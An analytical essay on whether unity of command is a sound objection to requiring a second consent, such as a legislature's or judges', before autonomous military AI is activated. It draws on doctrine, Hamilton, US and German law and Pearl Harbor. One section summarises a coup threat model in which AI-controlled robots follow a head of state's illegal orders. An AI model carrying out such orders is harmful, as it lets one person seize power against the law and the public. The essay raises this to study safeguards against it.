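# Unity of command objections to shared authorization of military AI

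## Unity of command, and why it is raised against shared authorization

Unity of command is the military principle that all forces assigned to one task answer to one responsible commander. Armies teach it as one of a short list of principles of war, and soldiers have long cited it against plans to split control of a force. Some people who worry about AI-run armies want a rule that no official may field or use such a force without someone else's consent, so that no one person can turn it against the country. Opponents now cite unity of command against this rule, arguing that a force answering to two authorities fights badly and acts late, and that nobody is accountable when it fails.

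Suppose a country has thirty thousand armed drones and ground robots in depots across its territory, and a neighbour is massing troops on the border. The weapons are fully autonomous, so once activated, each one selects and attacks targets without further human action. By law, the head of government can activate them only if a nine-member committee of the legislature agrees. The senior general wants them on the border tonight, but two committee members are not answering their phones, and a third asks why the proposed area of operations includes the capital. The general replies that the enemy will not wait for a committee, and that if the border falls, nobody will know whether to blame the government or the legislators. The third member answers that the committee exists to ask questions like the one about the capital.

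The case is invented, but the US military is moving toward forces of this kind. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2026 that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do" (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told Congress to expect a new "sub-unified command", a headquarters beneath one of the existing major commands (Common Dreams, *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*). In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove barriers to rapid deployment of AI, and a Senate committee approved a requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026; Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel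 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### Command and authorization

The general and the legislator disagree partly because they have different powers in mind. Operational command is the authority to direct forces by assigning tasks, moving units and ordering attacks. Authorization is the earlier decision that the state may use a force or weapon for a stated purpose and within stated limits. The committee has a share in authorization but no operational command.

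In US joint doctrine, the guidance common to all the American services, unity of command means that all forces operate under "a single responsible commander" with the authority to direct and employ them for a common purpose. Unity of effort is a looser condition in which bodies that do not share a commander, such as two allied armies or an army and an aid agency, cooperate toward a common goal. The chain of command is the succession of people through whom orders pass down and responsibility passes up.

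American practice divides operational command into formal grades, which Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a training paper, sets out. The head of a combatant command, one of the major US commands, holds an authority over assigned forces that he or she cannot delegate. Operational control, which covers organising forces and assigning them tasks, can pass to subordinates. Tactical control covers only the local direction of movements. *Authorities* also notes that commanders constantly use the word "authorities" although doctrine does not define it, that people often treat it as permission, and that it marks the "left and right limits" within which a commander is free to act. One of its examples is the president's decision in March 2011 to send no ground troops to Libya, which narrowed what planners could propose without giving the forces a second commander.

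The doctrinal definition requires that a commander have authority to "employ" the forces, and an objector can argue that a commander who must wait for a committee's approval lacks that authority. But every commander already has to wait for someone's approval. A general who may not cross a border until the president agrees still has undivided command of the troops while waiting. The definition doesn't specify whether that permission may come from two authorities instead of one.

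Shared authorization is a rule that requires the consent of more than one official or institution. A second approver is any person or body, other than the commander or head of government, whose consent the rule requires. A dual key requires two parties to consent before anyone releases a weapon or makes a strike. A threshold rule requires consent from a set number of approvers in a larger group. If the rule had required only five of the committee's nine members, the committee could have given its consent without the two who did not answer the phone. Pre-authorization is consent given in advance for defined situations, so that nobody has to ask when they arise. For example, the committee could have met in the spring and agreed that an invasion would release the force within fifty kilometres of the border and nowhere else.

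### Where the principle comes from

Napoleon made the best-known statement of the principle in a dispute that resembles the present one. In May 1796, as commander of France's Army of Italy, he wanted 15,000 men from General Kellermann's Army of the Alps. The Directory, the five-man executive that then governed France, replied that he could have the men if Kellermann came with them and the two split the command. Napoleon threatened to resign, and wrote that it was "better to have one bad general than to have two good ones". The Directory wanted to split the command because, according to a passage from Andrew Roberts's biography of Napoleon reprinted in Isegoria's *It would be better to have one bad general* (2024), no French government since General Dumouriez's treason in 1793 had wanted to give any one general too much power. Napoleon kept his undivided command, and three and a half years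 later he overthrew the Directory. He may well have been right to object to sharing command with Kellermann, but the directors were right to fear giving him too much power.

The Directory proposed putting two generals over one army, which the maxim forbids. Napoleon's letter does not address the separate question of who should decide whether France had an army in Italy at all.

Formal lists of principles came much later. The British officer J.F.C. Fuller worked out the first modern definitions in the late 1910s and early 1920s, and the British Army adopted his principles in its Field Service Regulations of 1920, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Origins Of The U.S. Army's Concept Of Combat Power* (2018). The 1920 list, which Armchair General reproduces, has "cooperation" rather than unity of command. Fuller's revised list of 1926 also omitted unity of command, although it opened with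 "direction". The US Army's first list, in 1921, used "cooperation" too. According to Glenn's *No More Principles of War?* (1998), the Army called that list "immutable", dropped it after 1928, and brought back a version in 1939 that included "unity of effort". "Unity of command" did not appear on the list in FM 100-5, the Army's main operations manual, until 1949.

This history matters here because it shows how the Army explained unity of command after adopting it, not because regiments had divided command in 1921. The 1954 edition of the manual, quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Best List Of The Principles Of War?* (2016), treats unity of command as a means of getting unity of effort. According to the manual, coordination can come "by direction or by cooperation", but the best way to get it is to give one commander the necessary authority, and its example of failure is Pearl Harbor.

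In 2016 the Joint Staff J7 went further on work with allies and civilian agencies. It wrote that US forces had "progressed beyond a singular demand for unity of command" and now sought unity of effort among partners who each keep their own powers. This was a training staff's view, not official policy, and it concerned partners who bring their own people to a task. It does not show that the Joint Staff would accept a partner with a veto over American units. Still, anyone who presents unity of command as a law without exceptions claims more for it than the US Army did when it wrote the principle down.

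The political version of the argument is older than any of these lists. Alexander Hamilton wrote *Federalist* No. 70 in March 1788 to persuade New York to support the proposed US Constitution. He argued that good government needs "energy in the executive", that the first ingredient of energy is unity, and that one person acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch", qualities that diminish with each person added. Ten days later, in *Federalist* No. 74, he applied the point to the army and navy, writing that the direction of war needs "the exercise of power by a single hand" more than any other business of government. Even the states that had paired their governors with a council had mostly left military authority to the governor alone.

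Hamilton saw two ways to destroy unity. A state can appoint two magistrates of equal rank, as Rome did with its consuls, or it can appoint one and subject him to the control of a council. The council is the closer parallel to a second approver, and Hamilton objected to it too. He thought that if the constitution required the council's concurrence, differences of opinion alone would cause "habitual feebleness" in the government, even if nobody on the council was plotting. He admitted that his objections applied with less force to a council than to two equal magistrates.

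Hamilton limited this argument to the executive, where the council he feared would sit. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement there promotes deliberation and checks the excesses of the majority. His objection therefore does not cover a second approver in the legislature, at least when the question is whether to use force rather than how to use it. The constitution he was defending left it to Congress to declare war.

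Federalist No. 70 offers less evidence than its reputation suggests. Hamilton himself wrote that the experience of other nations would "afford little instruction". He cited the quarrels of the Roman consuls, but then had to explain why they were not more frequent or more fatal. He attributed this partly to a custom of sending one consul to the distant provinces while the other governed the city. Otherwise, he relied on reasoning about human character.

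### Why anyone wants a second consent

*The Federalist 70* also denies that sharing executive power among several people protects liberty. Hamilton wrote that people can watch and suspect a lone executive more easily, and that one man cannot "unite so great a mass of influence" as several leaders acting together. He added that a council of six or twelve is small enough for an artful leader to capture. This argument assumes that one man needs other people to do anything large, so AI forces challenge it more than any other argument in the paper.

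Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the possibility that a head of state will use military AI to seize power illegally. Even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power even where the law does not. Drones and robots that fully replace soldiers could obey one person, who would no longer need soldiers' cooperation. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government under pressure from a rival hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict, and the robots carry out some illegal orders. A plotter would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

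Coup-proofing means organising armed forces so that no person or faction can use them to seize power. Requiring a second consent is one form of it, because the law then restores a role for some of the people whom the machines have made unnecessary. The Forethought researchers were writing about AI far more capable than anything available in early 2025, and the military danger they describe arises only if armed forces deploy it. Their advice to governments includes a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A government could follow that advice by requiring a second consent before activation, or by dividing the force among several commanders. Unity of command is a much stronger objection to dividing the force.

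### The objection as three claims

People who invoke unity of command against shared authorization tend to conflate three objections. These rest on different premises, so a proposal can be vulnerable to one but not another.

One complaint is that divided authority produces conflicting or missing orders. This holds only if two authorities can each direct the force, or can each stop it from getting any direction, and if they disagree at moments that matter. It also requires that a force with contradictory orders, or none, do worse than a force with a single mediocre order, which is Napoleon's maxim. Hamilton supplied the premise about disagreement. He argued that people oppose plans they had no hand in making, and that if they were consulted and disapproved, opposition becomes "an indispensable duty of self love".

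The objection about conflicting orders applies to command, not authorization, because a committee that can only answer yes or no cannot send a battalion north while the general sends it south. The objection about missing orders does apply to authorization, since a deadlocked committee leaves the robots in their depots. That is a disaster if the enemy is crossing the border, but it is what the rule is meant to do if the head of government wanted to send the robots into the capital.

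Armies that adopt AI cannot assume that command will stay unified, even if no second approver is required. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) that hasty and uneven adoption could itself erode unity of command, as operators act on a machine's prompts or different parts of a network generate competing recommendations. She imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires immediately on the system's recommendation and the other waits for a human to review it, so the strike comes late and the teams duplicate each other's work.

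The complaint about speed and readiness assumes that a second consent takes additional time, that this time falls within the period when action matters, and that the approver could not have consented earlier. The readiness part also assumes that commanders who cannot count on activation will plan and train less well, or that an enemy who knows the rule will strike while the approvers deliberate. The complaint bears directly on authorization, but its force depends on when the rule requires consent. A committee that consents once, before activation, delays the general once, while one that must approve every strike delays the general each time and has moved from authorization into operational command. For any situation that somebody foresaw, the approver can consent in advance, so the third assumption about time does not hold.

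Some who favour more human control accept that it takes time. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) of the US National Defense University propose layers of human oversight over military AI, from the designers who build in its basic logic to field supervisors who can halt it. They concede "some measure of delay" and argue that it allows better judgment about proportionality and the risk to bystanders. Their layers all sit within a structure of human command, so the concession does not show how much delay a legislature's consent would add.

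The remaining objection is that shared authority leaves nobody answerable. On this view, outsiders cannot tell which party was responsible for a shared decision, so each party can blame the other, and officials who expect to escape blame make worse decisions. Hamilton considered this one of his weightiest objections and thought it applied as much to a council as to two equal magistrates. He thought censure mattered more than punishment, because officials prove unfit for trust far more often than they prove guilty of a crime. His example was New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell whose influence had produced them.

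This complaint applies to both command and authorization. In command, it bears on the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. A court applying the doctrine must be able to identify the commander. For authorization, the complaint's weak premise is that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible. New Yorkers were at a loss because they could not see who had pushed for which appointee. If each approver has to sign a recorded yes or no, the public can at least see who consented, though the two signatories may still blame each other when things go wrong.

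### Who has made the objection

Retired officers who discussed military AI in 2026 were often arguing about something other than unity of command. Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of US Army Futures Command, comes closest to raising it against shared authorization. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he and Aaron Poynton, a defence technology executive, argued that a rigid requirement for real-time human approval could increase civilian deaths, cause American deaths and weaken deterrence. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire, with seconds to confirm a target that the machine has already detected, tracked and classified. They write that the operator's click to confirm may "become a ritual".

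In Wesley and Poynton's alternative, a commander authorizes the system for one hour, in a defined area, against enemy armoured vehicles, with abort procedures and a record of every action. The dispute is about when human judgment should enter a single chain of command. Wesley and Poynton do not discuss consent from another branch of government, and their preference for limits set in advance is compatible with pre-authorization.

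The former commanders interviewed in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* do not discuss it either. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, favours using AI to help select targets because it can sift far more information than analysts. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, accepts AI help in finding and striking targets but wants commanders and operators to keep their judgment over the use of force. Ross Coffman, a retired Army lieutenant general, warns that adversaries are developing weapons that fire without waiting for a person.

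These are only a few voices, and other officers may have explicitly objected to cross-branch approval. Someone who wants to raise unity of command against a particular proposal will probably have to borrow the argument from related disputes: whether a president should be able to order a nuclear launch alone, how far a legislature may limit a war, and whether a company may restrict what the military does with its AI. An argument that succeeds in one of these disputes rests on assumptions about how much time there is and who is entitled to decide, and those assumptions may not hold for thirty thousand robots stored in depots. A president facing incoming missiles may have minutes, while a government activating stored robots may have days. A legislature that limits a war is not choosing targets, and a company is a supplier with no constitutional role in the decision.

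## Working out which authority a proposal divides

Supporters of a second consent answer the unity-of-command objection by arguing that authorization is separate from operational command, so a second approver need not share in command. In the example of the depots, the nine legislators take part only in the decision to release the force. Once they agree, the general alone decides which robots go where, what they attack and when they pull back, and no unit receives an order from a legislator.

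Whether this reply works depends on what a proposal allows the second approver to do. The approver may pick targets in practice even though its role is nominally to "authorize", or it may hold a veto that sounds frightening but gives it no say in the fighting. American law and German practice both help distinguish these two cases.

### The division in US law

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armed forces, regulate their use and control funding. Article II makes the president commander in chief. These powers overlap, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution*, a House committee in 1973 described the overlap as a "twilight zone" of concurrent authority.

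Hamilton wanted one person to direct war, but he did not think this gave that person the power to start one. In *Federalist* No. 69 he assured New Yorkers that the president's military power would "amount to nothing more than the supreme command and direction" of the forces. Unlike the president, the British king could also declare war and raise and regulate fleets and armies.

Congress soon required by law that a second official consent to some uses of force. The country's main military force was then the militia, made up of part-time soldiers organised by the states. Under the Militia Act of 1792, the president could call out the militia against an invasion at his own discretion, but to use it to enforce the law at home, he first needed a federal judge to certify that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals. In 1794, when people in western Pennsylvania rose against a tax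 on whiskey, President Washington waited for Supreme Court Justice James Wilson's certificate before calling out the militia. Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, a history of how presidents have responded to legal limits on their war powers, describe the judge as a neutral arbiter between the president and the force.

The Act of 1792 treated foreign invasion and trouble at home differently, which is roughly what the general and the suspicious legislator would each want. But Congress dropped the certificate in 1795, though it kept the rule that the militia could enforce domestic law only until thirty days into the next session of Congress.

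In *Little v. Bareme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that an executive order could not make lawful a seizure at sea that a statute excluded. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorized the president to have American ships stopped and seized if they were sailing *to* French ports. The secretary of the navy told his captains to seize ships sailing to *or from* them, which made the law harder to evade. In December 1799 Captain Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship he suspected of being American, on its way from a French port. Chief Justice Marshall thought the president might have had power to order such seizures if Congress had said nothing, but Congress had specified how to carry out the law. Little had to pay damages to the ship's owner.

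Captain Little had one chain of command throughout. Congress had limited what anyone in that chain could lawfully order, but no legislator ever gave him an instruction. The case also shows that such limits can be hard on subordinates, since Little was held liable for damages even though he had obeyed his orders. Marshall admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse him.

The modern framework comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories by Congress's position on them. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, he must rely on his independent powers. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power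 is "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. A president who activated an AI force without the consent a statute required would be in the third category.

### Whether some conditions intrude on presidential power

Defenders of the presidency reply that Congress cannot control certain decisions, even by statute. They can cite Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The administration of George W. Bush made a much broader claim in 2007, when it threatened to veto a defence bill. It argued that laws purporting to direct or prohibit the use of the armed forces are unconstitutional because the Constitution makes the president alone commander in chief. If that is right, a law requiring a second consent is invalid even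 if it is drafted to avoid operational command.

Barron and Lederman reviewed every instance they could find since 1789 in which a president claimed a war power that Congress could not regulate. They accept one such power, which they call superintendence. It requires that the president remain at the top of the military chain of command. Under this principle, Congress could not put the Army chief of staff in charge of a war and shield that officer from the president's direction. They think President Andrew Johnson's administration was probably right to object after the Civil War, when Congress in effect moved command of the army in the defeated South from Johnson to General Grant.

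Barron and Lederman do not accept that history gives presidents a general power to ignore limits on how and where they use force. They argue that the executive branch did not unequivocally assert so broad a power until 1950, and asserted it inconsistently afterwards. Congress had meanwhile passed intrusive limits, some during wars, and the Supreme Court had never struck one down for invading the commander in chief's core powers. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt stayed within legal limits on sending troops to Iceland and torpedo boats to Britain. Barron and Lederman conclude that presidents have long fought under legislative restrictions without clearly endangering the country.

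The history Barron and Lederman describe is good evidence against the claim that any legal limit destroys command. It is weaker evidence for requiring a second approver, because most of the limits were rules that Congress set by statute. The president had to obey them but did not have to ask anyone for approval. Barron and Lederman also concede that history does not settle the constitutional question, that presidents would have some basis for disregarding a restriction if the nation's survival required it, and that courts will probably avoid ruling on battlefield limits.

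American law also makes some second approvers much safer legally than others. Barron and Lederman note that a statute generally may not give a part of Congress power to intervene in executive decisions. A US version of the nine-member committee would therefore probably fail in court. A law that forbade activation until Congress passed an authorizing act would avoid that problem. An official inside the executive branch whom the president could neither overrule nor dismiss might breach superintendence, at least if the official exercised military judgment. A judge who applies a legal standard, as Justice Wilson did, is legally safer, since judges already approve domestic electronic surveillance in national security cases.

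An objector who relies on the rule against committees is no longer arguing from unity of command, because the same rule would stop a committee from approving deportations.

### The War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution, the main American attempt to enforce Congress's share in the decision to fight, has a poor record. Congress passed it in 1973 over President Nixon's veto, after a US bombing campaign in Cambodia that Congress had not authorized. The Resolution recognizes a president's power to send forces into hostilities only if Congress has declared war or otherwise authorized force, or if the United States, its territories or its forces have been attacked. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress has not approved within 60 days, the president must stop, with a 30-day extension allowed for an orderly withdrawal, as the Congressional Research Service's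 *War Powers Issues* explains.

Congress also gave itself the power to end a war sooner by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that legislative vetoes of this kind are unconstitutional. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions, but a president can veto those. According to PolitiFact, Congress passed resolutions to limit Donald Trump's war powers on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but neither had enough support to override his veto.

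The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 tested nearly every part of this system. When the 60-day deadline arrived on 1 May, the White House wrote to Congress that a ceasefire on 7 April had ended hostilities and therefore stopped the clock. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects this argument. In June both chambers passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw, the Senate by 50 votes to 48. No Congress had done this since 1973, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force.

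Trump then declared the ceasefire over and resumed bombing. His administration appeared to treat the new strikes as separate hostilities with a new 60-day limit, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026), which considers the war illegal. Another attempt to stop the war failed in the Senate in September, and an advocacy group sued that month to have the war declared unconstitutional, according to Hurowitz's *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (2026). The war was still going on in late November. Democrats had won both chambers by then, but Anderson calculated in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) that they would still lack the votes to defeat a Senate filibuster on their own, let alone override a veto.

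These failures count against the Resolution as a safeguard, but they do not show that it divided command, because nobody in Congress gave orders to a ship or a squadron. Trump complained that the June vote gave "comfort" to Iran and made his job harder. A public vote against a war may well encourage the enemy, but that is a different harm from conflicting orders.

The Resolution is weak largely because a president can act first, and Congress must then find the votes to stop him. A rule that keeps weapons locked until a second approver consents would reverse that burden, because the force would stay in its depots if the approver did nothing. Writers in Just Security favour a similar reversal through an automatic ban on funding for unauthorized offensive wars. They point out that Congress eventually ended the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off money.

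The Resolution also depends on the word "hostilities", which Congress left undefined and presidents have interpreted to suit themselves. A rule for AI forces could depend instead on a physical event, such as someone activating the weapons. A head of government who could activate them alone could still ignore the rule, so a legal requirement for consent would need a technical lock to enforce it.

Requiring consent first can delay the response to an attack that has already begun. Congress has acted quickly in such cases. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. However, both votes followed attacks on American territory, and the forces at Pearl Harbor defended themselves without waiting for a vote. A workable rule needs an exception for repelling an attack, and its drafters have to prevent a government from stretching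 that exception.

### German parliamentary approval

On 12 July 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government must obtain the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, to a deployment of armed forces, in principle before it begins. The court called this consent "constitutive", meaning that the deployment's legality depends on it. IFSH's *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, a paper by a commission of German security researchers, adds that the court's 2009 judgment on the EU's Lisbon Treaty protected the requirement from European integration.

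The court had suggested that legislators set out the details in a statute. After about ten years of practice, the Bundestag did so in the Parliamentary Participation Act, adopted in December 2004 and in force from March 2005, according to its publication *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr*. The Act covers deployments of armed forces outside Germany.

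German law separates the Bundestag's vote on a deployment from operational command. The Bundestag may only approve or reject the government's request, and the government or the defence minister decides the operational details, according to the legal study *Das Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*. The Bundestag's defence committee reviews missions regularly but does not direct them. The Bundestag can also revoke its consent, and the government must then bring the forces home.

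Under section 5 of the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2005), a deployment that cannot wait because of imminent danger does not need the Bundestag's prior consent, but the government must then seek its agreement as soon as possible. The Act also has a category for low-intensity deployments, such as a reconnaissance party that carries weapons only for self-defence.

In 2011 German forces flew 132 people, 22 of them Germans, out of Nafurah in Libya without a Bundestag vote. The Greens demanded that the government seek a mandate afterwards, but the foreign minister replied that a humanitarian operation did not need one. The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) ruled that the government did not have to seek the Bundestag's consent for an emergency operation that had already ended. *German court clears the way for military deployments without parliamentary approval* (Bach, 2015),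 published on the World Socialist Web Site, attacked the decision as a further weakening of the Bundestag's rights.

But in a case that the opposition FDP brought over NATO air surveillance above Turkey in 2003, the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) held that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval. Both disputes were about where the rule applies, much as American disputes are about what counts as "hostilities", but in Germany a court decided them.

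The evidence on speed is limited. By September 2013 the Bundestag had approved more than 70 government requests under the Act (Brose 2013, *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad*), so requiring parliamentary consent did not prevent Germany from deploying forces. But the figure does not measure how long the votes took, and it omits any mission the government never proposed because it expected to lose or wanted to avoid a debate. A planned mission abroad also usually leaves more time for a vote than an invasion does.

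Evidence about allies' confidence is more indirect. Brose, a diplomat who advised on the drafting of the Act and later served at Germany's mission to NATO, wanted to reform it in a limited way. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) explains in *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025) that the Bundestag must approve a deployment even when NATO invokes Article 5, its promise of collective defence. In theory the Bundestag could refuse, though this would probably conflict with Germany's treaty obligations, and the service thinks the Bundestag has little political room to do so. An ally whose plans depend on German troops therefore has to allow for some chance of a refusal. It is hard to tell from the law alone how much this worries allied planners or changes what they ask of Germany.

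If an enemy attacks Germany itself, the procedure is simpler. The Bundestag, with the consent of the chamber that represents the federal states, declares a "state of defence", and the same vote authorizes deployments at home and abroad. If the attack prevents the authorities from acting at once, the constitution treats the declaration as made when the attack began. This rule could be a useful model for the case of the general who cannot reach two legislators.

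Germany shows that a parliament can hold a veto over deployments while the armed forces keep a single chain of command. It is not evidence that such a veto would stop a coup, because the German law covers deployments abroad and a government planning a coup would use its forces at home.

### Questions to put to a proposal

The labels in a bill are a poor guide to which authority it divides, so the questions below concern what the second approver could do once the force is in use.

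1. **Can it issue orders to units?** A power to halt or redirect some units while others carry on counts as a power to give orders, even if the bill describes it as a safeguard.
2. **Can it choose targets or methods?** An outer limit, such as a ban on operating in the country's own cities, leaves the choice to the commander. A power to go through the commander's target list and remove items does not.
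3. **Can it withdraw consent during an operation, and what do the forces do then?** A proposal should specify how much notice the commander gets, who directs the withdrawal and whether the forces may defend themselves while they leave.

If the second approver can give orders or choose targets, the proposal divides operational command and the unity of command objection applies. The power to withdraw authorization is harder to classify. A legislature that can authorize a war should presumably be able to end one, and the German rule allows this without making the Bundestag a commander. But a withdrawal that takes effect instantly during a battle works like an order to cease fire, and it comes from someone who may not know where the units are.

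Suppose a coastal country keeps two thousand autonomous patrol boats in port. The navy may activate them only if two members of a three-judge panel certify that a foreign force has attacked or is about to. Each certificate lasts fourteen days and excludes the country's own harbours. Once the panel has signed, the admiral chooses the boats, their routes, their targets and the timing, and the judges have no communication link to the fleet. If they decline to renew the certificate, the admiral brings the boats home, and the boats may defend themselves on the way.

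The judges in this example share only authorization, so the admiral cannot fairly say that the fleet has two commanders. The admiral may still complain that finding two judges at night takes too long, or that fourteen days is too short for a campaign, but those complaints are about delay and planning.

Suppose another country posts a parliamentary commissioner to the headquarters of its drone force, and the law calls her work "authorization". Every morning she approves or rejects the targets on the general's list, and she can freeze any group of drones from her own console. The general plans to destroy two bridges to keep enemy tanks from crossing a river. She approves the northern bridge but rejects the southern one, which is close to a town. Later, after a report of civilians on the road, she freezes the drones guarding the southern bridge, and the tanks cross it.

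The commissioner may have been right about the town, but the general's plan needed both bridges, and she turned it into a different plan for which neither of them was responsible. The law divided command in this case, and replying that she only "authorized" strikes would not answer the objection.

### Where the distinction weakens

Many proposals will fall between the judges and the commissioner. A body that can approve or reject each target but cannot propose any is a difficult case. Each decision on its own looks like authorization, but a body that rejects everything except bridges has in effect chosen to attack bridges, and a commander who knows its preferences will stop proposing anything else. The United Nations had this kind of power in Bosnia, where a "dual key" arrangement required both its approval and NATO's for air strikes. Drafters can avoid much of the problem by having the second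 approver consent to classes of target in advance, which leaves the commander to choose the individual targets.

Detailed conditions can have the same effect without any further vote. A rule that the robots must stay within fifty kilometres of the border only sets a limit, but a rule that they must advance along one named road, in daylight, in groups of no more than twenty, is a plan of attack. Barron and Lederman accept that Congress has no power to write rules so comprehensive that they leave nothing to command, but they consider the prospect fanciful, partly because no statute could cover the innumerable decisions a war involves. That argument is weaker for machines, because a legislature could require developers to build its rules into the software. The software would then apply them to every movement of every robot, and the commander could not depart from them when the situation changed.

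Fully autonomous weapons also make it harder to tell which authority a proposal divides. When a government sends soldiers to a border, officers make many decisions between the authorization and the first shot, and they can slow down, ask for clarification or refuse. With a fully autonomous weapon, whoever sets the area, target types and duration has already settled much of what officers would ordinarily decide on the spot. An approver who must agree to those settings is therefore approving something close to the attack itself. The same would be true of a second official whose consent a president needed to launch nuclear weapons.

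The short distance between activating the weapons and using them strengthens the objection, since it puts the second approver nearer to the fighting. It also strengthens the case for a second consent, because once the weapons are active there may be no soldier left who could refuse an unlawful order. Anyone who cites that short distance as a reason to leave the decision to one person has to address both effects.

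A proposal can restore some of the distance by dividing activation into two steps. The second approver would first agree to unlock the weapons for a stated purpose, within a broad area and for a limited time. The commander would then choose the settings for each mission within those bounds, without asking again. In the depot example, the legislators could release the robots for the border region but exclude the capital, and the general could decide that night which robots to send and what they should attack.

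The two steps work only if the outer limits leave room for real choices. Permission to attack one column of tanks on one road in the next hour would leave the general almost nothing to decide. Permission to use the whole force anywhere for a year would leave the general free to fight, but the legislators would have no say if the head of government turned the robots against the capital in the eleventh month.

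Autonomous weapons also make consent harder to withdraw. A commander can tell a battalion to stop and bring it back in good order, but if an enemy is jamming the radio link to a group of drones, the drones would keep operating after consent had lapsed. Weapons with a built-in time limit will stop without a signal, but possibly in the middle of defending a town, so the commander needs to know the limit before sending them.

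## Checking the objection against failures of divided command

Officers who defend unity of command usually cite battles as evidence. The US Army's 1954 manual cited Pearl Harbor, and later writers added Leyte Gulf, the air war over North Vietnam and the 1993 raid in Mogadishu. In all four, several commanders directed forces in the same place, and nobody nearby had authority over all of them. Whether these failures count against requiring a second consent for AI forces depends on which order was not given in each case and whether a single commander would have given it.

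### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Lieutenant General Walter Short and Admiral Husband Kimmel shared the defence of Hawaii. Short commanded the Army's forces there, whose main task was to protect the Pacific Fleet in harbour, and Kimmel commanded the fleet. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) points out that the Army and Navy were separate departments that each reported directly to the president. Under their joint plans, the Navy would fly long-distance patrols to find an approaching enemy, while the Army would run the radar, the fighters and the anti-aircraft guns.

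On 27 November 1941 Washington warned both men that war with Japan might be close. Short expected sabotage. According to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, he ordered the lowest of three alerts and had his aircraft parked close together so guards could watch them more easily. He reported this to Washington, and nobody there told him it was not enough. Kimmel had about fifty long-range patrol planes but preferred to keep them ready for war rather than use them for partial searches, and three were in the air when the Japanese arrived.

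Each commander relied on the other to do something that was not being done. Short assumed that the Navy was searching the distant ocean, and Kimmel assumed that the Army would alert its radar, guns and fighters, according to the congressional findings collected in the Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946). They also failed to share what they knew. Kimmel had learned that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, but he did not think it vital and did not tell Short, who later said that nothing else would have affected him more. On the morning of the attack, the destroyer *Ward* sank a submarine near the harbour at about 6:37, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, more than an hour before the first bombs fell. The Navy did not tell Short about that either, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*.

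The attack on Pearl Harbor lasted less than two hours. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), which Congress set up after the war, counted 3,435 American casualties and 188 aircraft and eight battleships lost or severely damaged. Japan lost fewer than a hundred people. The committee held the Army and Navy commands in Hawaii directly responsible, found "a complete failure" of liaison between them, and recommended unity of command at all military and naval outposts. Leaders in Washington had reached the same view within days of the attack and put the Army's forces in Hawaii under the Navy.

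This is good evidence that two commanders can each leave a gap that the other is supposed to fill, but it is less clear that a single commander would have been ready. On 27 November Kimmel asked his war plans officer about the chances of a surprise raid on Oahu, and the officer answered "none". No other naval officer present disagreed, and Short saw no reason to. A single commander who shared that belief would at least have known that nobody was flying patrols, but he might well have left the aircraft parked in rows. The two services had drawn up plans for unity of command earlier in 1941, but neither tried to invoke them.

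The committee doubted that organisation explained everything. It wrote that no amount of coordination could "compensate for lack of alertness and imagination", and it also criticised intelligence and planning officers in Washington. Time reported that two Republican senators went further in a minority report and blamed President Roosevelt and his secretaries.

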